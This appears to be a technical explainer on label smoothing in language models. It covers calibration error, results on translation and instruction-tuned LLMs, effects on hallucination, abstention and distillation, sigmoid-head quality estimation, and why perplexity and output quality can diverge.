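A model is well calibrated if its predictions are right as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 80 percent of those with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by their stated probability and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

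A large network trained on one-hot targets is nearly as confident on new text as on text it has seen, but it is right less often on new text. With smoothed targets, training stops raising the probability of the target token at about 0.9.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that smoothing cut the calibration error of an English–German translator from 0.056 to 0.019. Raising the unsmoothed model's temperature to 1.13 cut the error to 0.018 without retraining, but recovered only part of the gain in BLEU, so better calibration doesn't fully explain why smoothing improves translation.

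Smoothing also applies the same target of 0.9 whether a model is right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. *Decoding and Diversity* argues that it isn't a valid calibration procedure. On a small translation data set, *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found that smoothing reduced calibration error by about 6 percentage points but left a clear gap between confidence and accuracy.

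Good calibration on tokens doesn't guarantee good calibration on sentences. Liang and colleagues added up the probabilities of the 200 best English–German translations that beam search found for each sentence. The smoothed model's total averaged 0.031, although the reference was among those translations 13.6 percent of the time. The unsmoothed model's total averaged 0.097. A small shortfall per token is enough to cause this. Over 30 tokens, probabilities of 0.95 multiply to 0.21, compared with 0.55 for probabilities of 0.98.

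Instruction tuning tends to make large language models overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, added smoothing of 0.1 at that stage. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, for models tuned on one instruction dataset.

| Model | Accuracy, unsmoothed (%) | Accuracy, smoothed (%) | Calibration error, unsmoothed | Calibration error, smoothed |
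|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1 | 64.6 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Two other sets of instructions gave the same pattern on this exam, with accuracy never changing by more than 1.1 points. (On HellaSwag, another of the tests, two different models have identical figures for one set of instructions, so that part of the results probably contains a copying error.)

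Smoothing did much less for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models' vectors having fewer dimensions, which limits how far apart the logits can be. With a large vocabulary, such a model can't concentrate its probability enough to become overconfident, and smoothing can't help an underconfident model. Gemma2-2B fits this explanation poorly. It is small and has one of the largest vocabularies, yet it improved most. Huang and colleagues credit the cap that Gemma2 places on its logits, but a cap should make overconfidence harder.

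### Hallucination

Confident errors are part of hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported statements. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, attribute hallucination to one-hot targets and partly replace them with the predictions of a larger model, the teacher. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions and tested them on summaries of news articles. One measure used a trained network to judge whether the article supports the summary. The other used the model's attention weights, which show which parts of the text it draws on, to detect unsupported passages. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the version that relied most on the teacher.

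| Model and articles | Supported by article: ordinary (%) | Supported: teacher (%) | Attention measure: ordinary (%) | Attention measure: teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 | 87.7 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBC | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBC | 79.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
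| Qwen2.5-7B, BBC | 76.0 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

The first measure improved slightly in all six cases, but the second fell in three of them, and many of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test label smoothing, so their results can't show whether the gains came from the softer targets or from the teacher's knowledge.

### Abstaining when unsure

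A system can avoid some errors by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. This works only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration doesn't ensure. A model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer and is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the harm to the gradient. If the model's top answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong, smoothing adds this much to the gradient on its logit, for a share $\epsilon$ and $K$ options:

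$$\epsilon(1 - e) - \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Smoothing lowers the model's confidence most in the answers that are most likely to be right. With a share of 0.1 and many options, the extra downward push is about 0.1 for an answer that is almost certainly right and about 0.05 for one that is right half the time.

The main experiments used images. In one test, a classifier was given a mixture of photographs and sketches, and only the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence were counted. Of these, 1.8 percent were wrong without smoothing, 5.2 percent with a smoothing share of 0.1 and 10 percent with a share of 0.3. Dividing each set of logits by its overall size before comparing answers removed most of this kind of increase in errors. Xia and colleagues explain that, at the same predicted probability, a smoothed model's wrong answers tend to have higher top logits than its right ones, so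 the division lowers their rank. Their argument depends only on the loss, so it should apply to text too, at least for choices with one right answer.

### Teaching a smaller model

Smoothed models can also make poor teachers. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with label smoothing and another with one-hot targets and dropout, which also reduces overfitting. The smoothed teacher had a lower error rate than the other teacher (0.59 percent against 0.67), but its student had a higher error rate than the other student (0.91 percent against 0.74).

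Distillation works partly because a teacher model's probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right. Label smoothing gives all wrong answers the same target, and Müller and colleagues found that a teacher trained this way loses much of the information about which answers resemble each other.

### Several valid continuations

When a sentence has several good wordings, even a calibrated model may give each one a low probability. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the translation "Brief note on the press – Friday". People rated it 0.98 out of 1, but the model gave it a probability of 0.02. The first word, "Brief", had a probability of 0.19 because the model also gave 0.40 to "Short" and 0.34 to "A".

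Label smoothing can't give every acceptable word a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The softmax estimates how often writers choose a word, not whether the word is acceptable, so a low probability for an acceptable word isn't an error in the model.

Dinh and Niehues therefore add a second output layer to a finished model. It gives each token a separate score between 0 and 1 by means of the sigmoid function, so "Brief" and "Short" can both score highly. Training raises the score of the reference token, $s_{\text{ref}}$, and lowers the scores of a set $\mathcal{N}$ of ten sampled wrong tokens:

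$$L = -\log s_{\text{ref}} - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}} \log(1 - s_v)$$

The set leaves out tokens that the original model gives an unusually high probability, since these may be valid alternatives. Training neither rewards nor penalises them at that position. For one translation model, this exemption raised the correlation between the scores and translation quality from 0.209 to 0.508.

The table gives more of these correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Pooled" is a simpler method by the same researchers that gives each likely token the combined probability of all the likely tokens. COMET Kiwi is a network trained on people's ratings of translations.

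| Translations judged | Ordinary probability | Pooled | Sigmoid head | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's own, English–German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| OLMo's own, English–German | 0.195 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.588 |
| Other systems', general text (Tower, average) | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Other systems', biomedical (Tower, average) | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

Pooling alone produced most of the gain for Tower, so the original model already contained much of the information. The new layer doesn't change the text the model writes. It depends on the model's own ranking to identify valid alternatives, so a confident mistake would also go unpenalized.

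### Why perplexity and quality can part

Perplexity depends on the exact probability of each reference token, while a search for the most likely output depends mainly on how the candidates rank. Multiplying every reference probability by 0.9 raises perplexity by 11 percent without changing which token ranks first. In the English–German results that Müller and colleagues cite, smoothing raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, or 5 percent, while BLEU rose from 25.3 to 25.8. Perplexity rose by less than 11 percent, which suggests that better predictions offset part of the increase caused by smoothing.

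Other training methods can also raise perplexity while improving output scores. *Data Diversification* (2019) reports translation models with higher perplexity and higher BLEU than the baseline on five tasks. In *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020), the dialogue model with the lowest perplexity, 19.69, scored 0.71 for sensible and specific replies. Two models trained on whole sequences had higher perplexities but scored 0.84 and 1.15.

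A worse perplexity can signal more or less harm, depending on which words received the lost probability. Suppose writers choose "glad" 60 percent of the time and "happy" 40 percent.

| Model | "glad" | "happy" | Unsuitable words | Perplexity | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.96 | glad |
| Smoothed | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 2.18 | glad |
| Sharpened | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.18 | glad |
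| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.13 | happy |

Smoothing and sharpening raise the model's perplexity by the same 11 percent. Neither does any harm if a program always takes the most likely word. If it samples, the smoothed model produces an unsuitable word one time in ten, which can ruin the text, while the sharpened model loses only some variety. EMO's worse perplexity on the generator's text probably came from sharpening.

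Remeasuring perplexity at the best temperature partly corrects for a model whose probabilities are too flat or too sharp. After this correction, Turumtaev's thresholded model had better perplexity than a model trained the ordinary way, but perplexity still doesn't show which model will translate better. Müller and colleagues' translation model trained without label smoothing gave the reference translations more probability than the smoothed model at every temperature they tried, yet never matched the smoothed model's best BLEU score.

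A worse score is more serious when the model ranks wrong words first, because neither lowering the temperature nor subtracting a constant changes the ranking. Perplexity alone can miss this problem. In the table, the reversed model has better perplexity than two models that choose the more common word. Counting how often the model ranks the reference word first would reveal the reversal.
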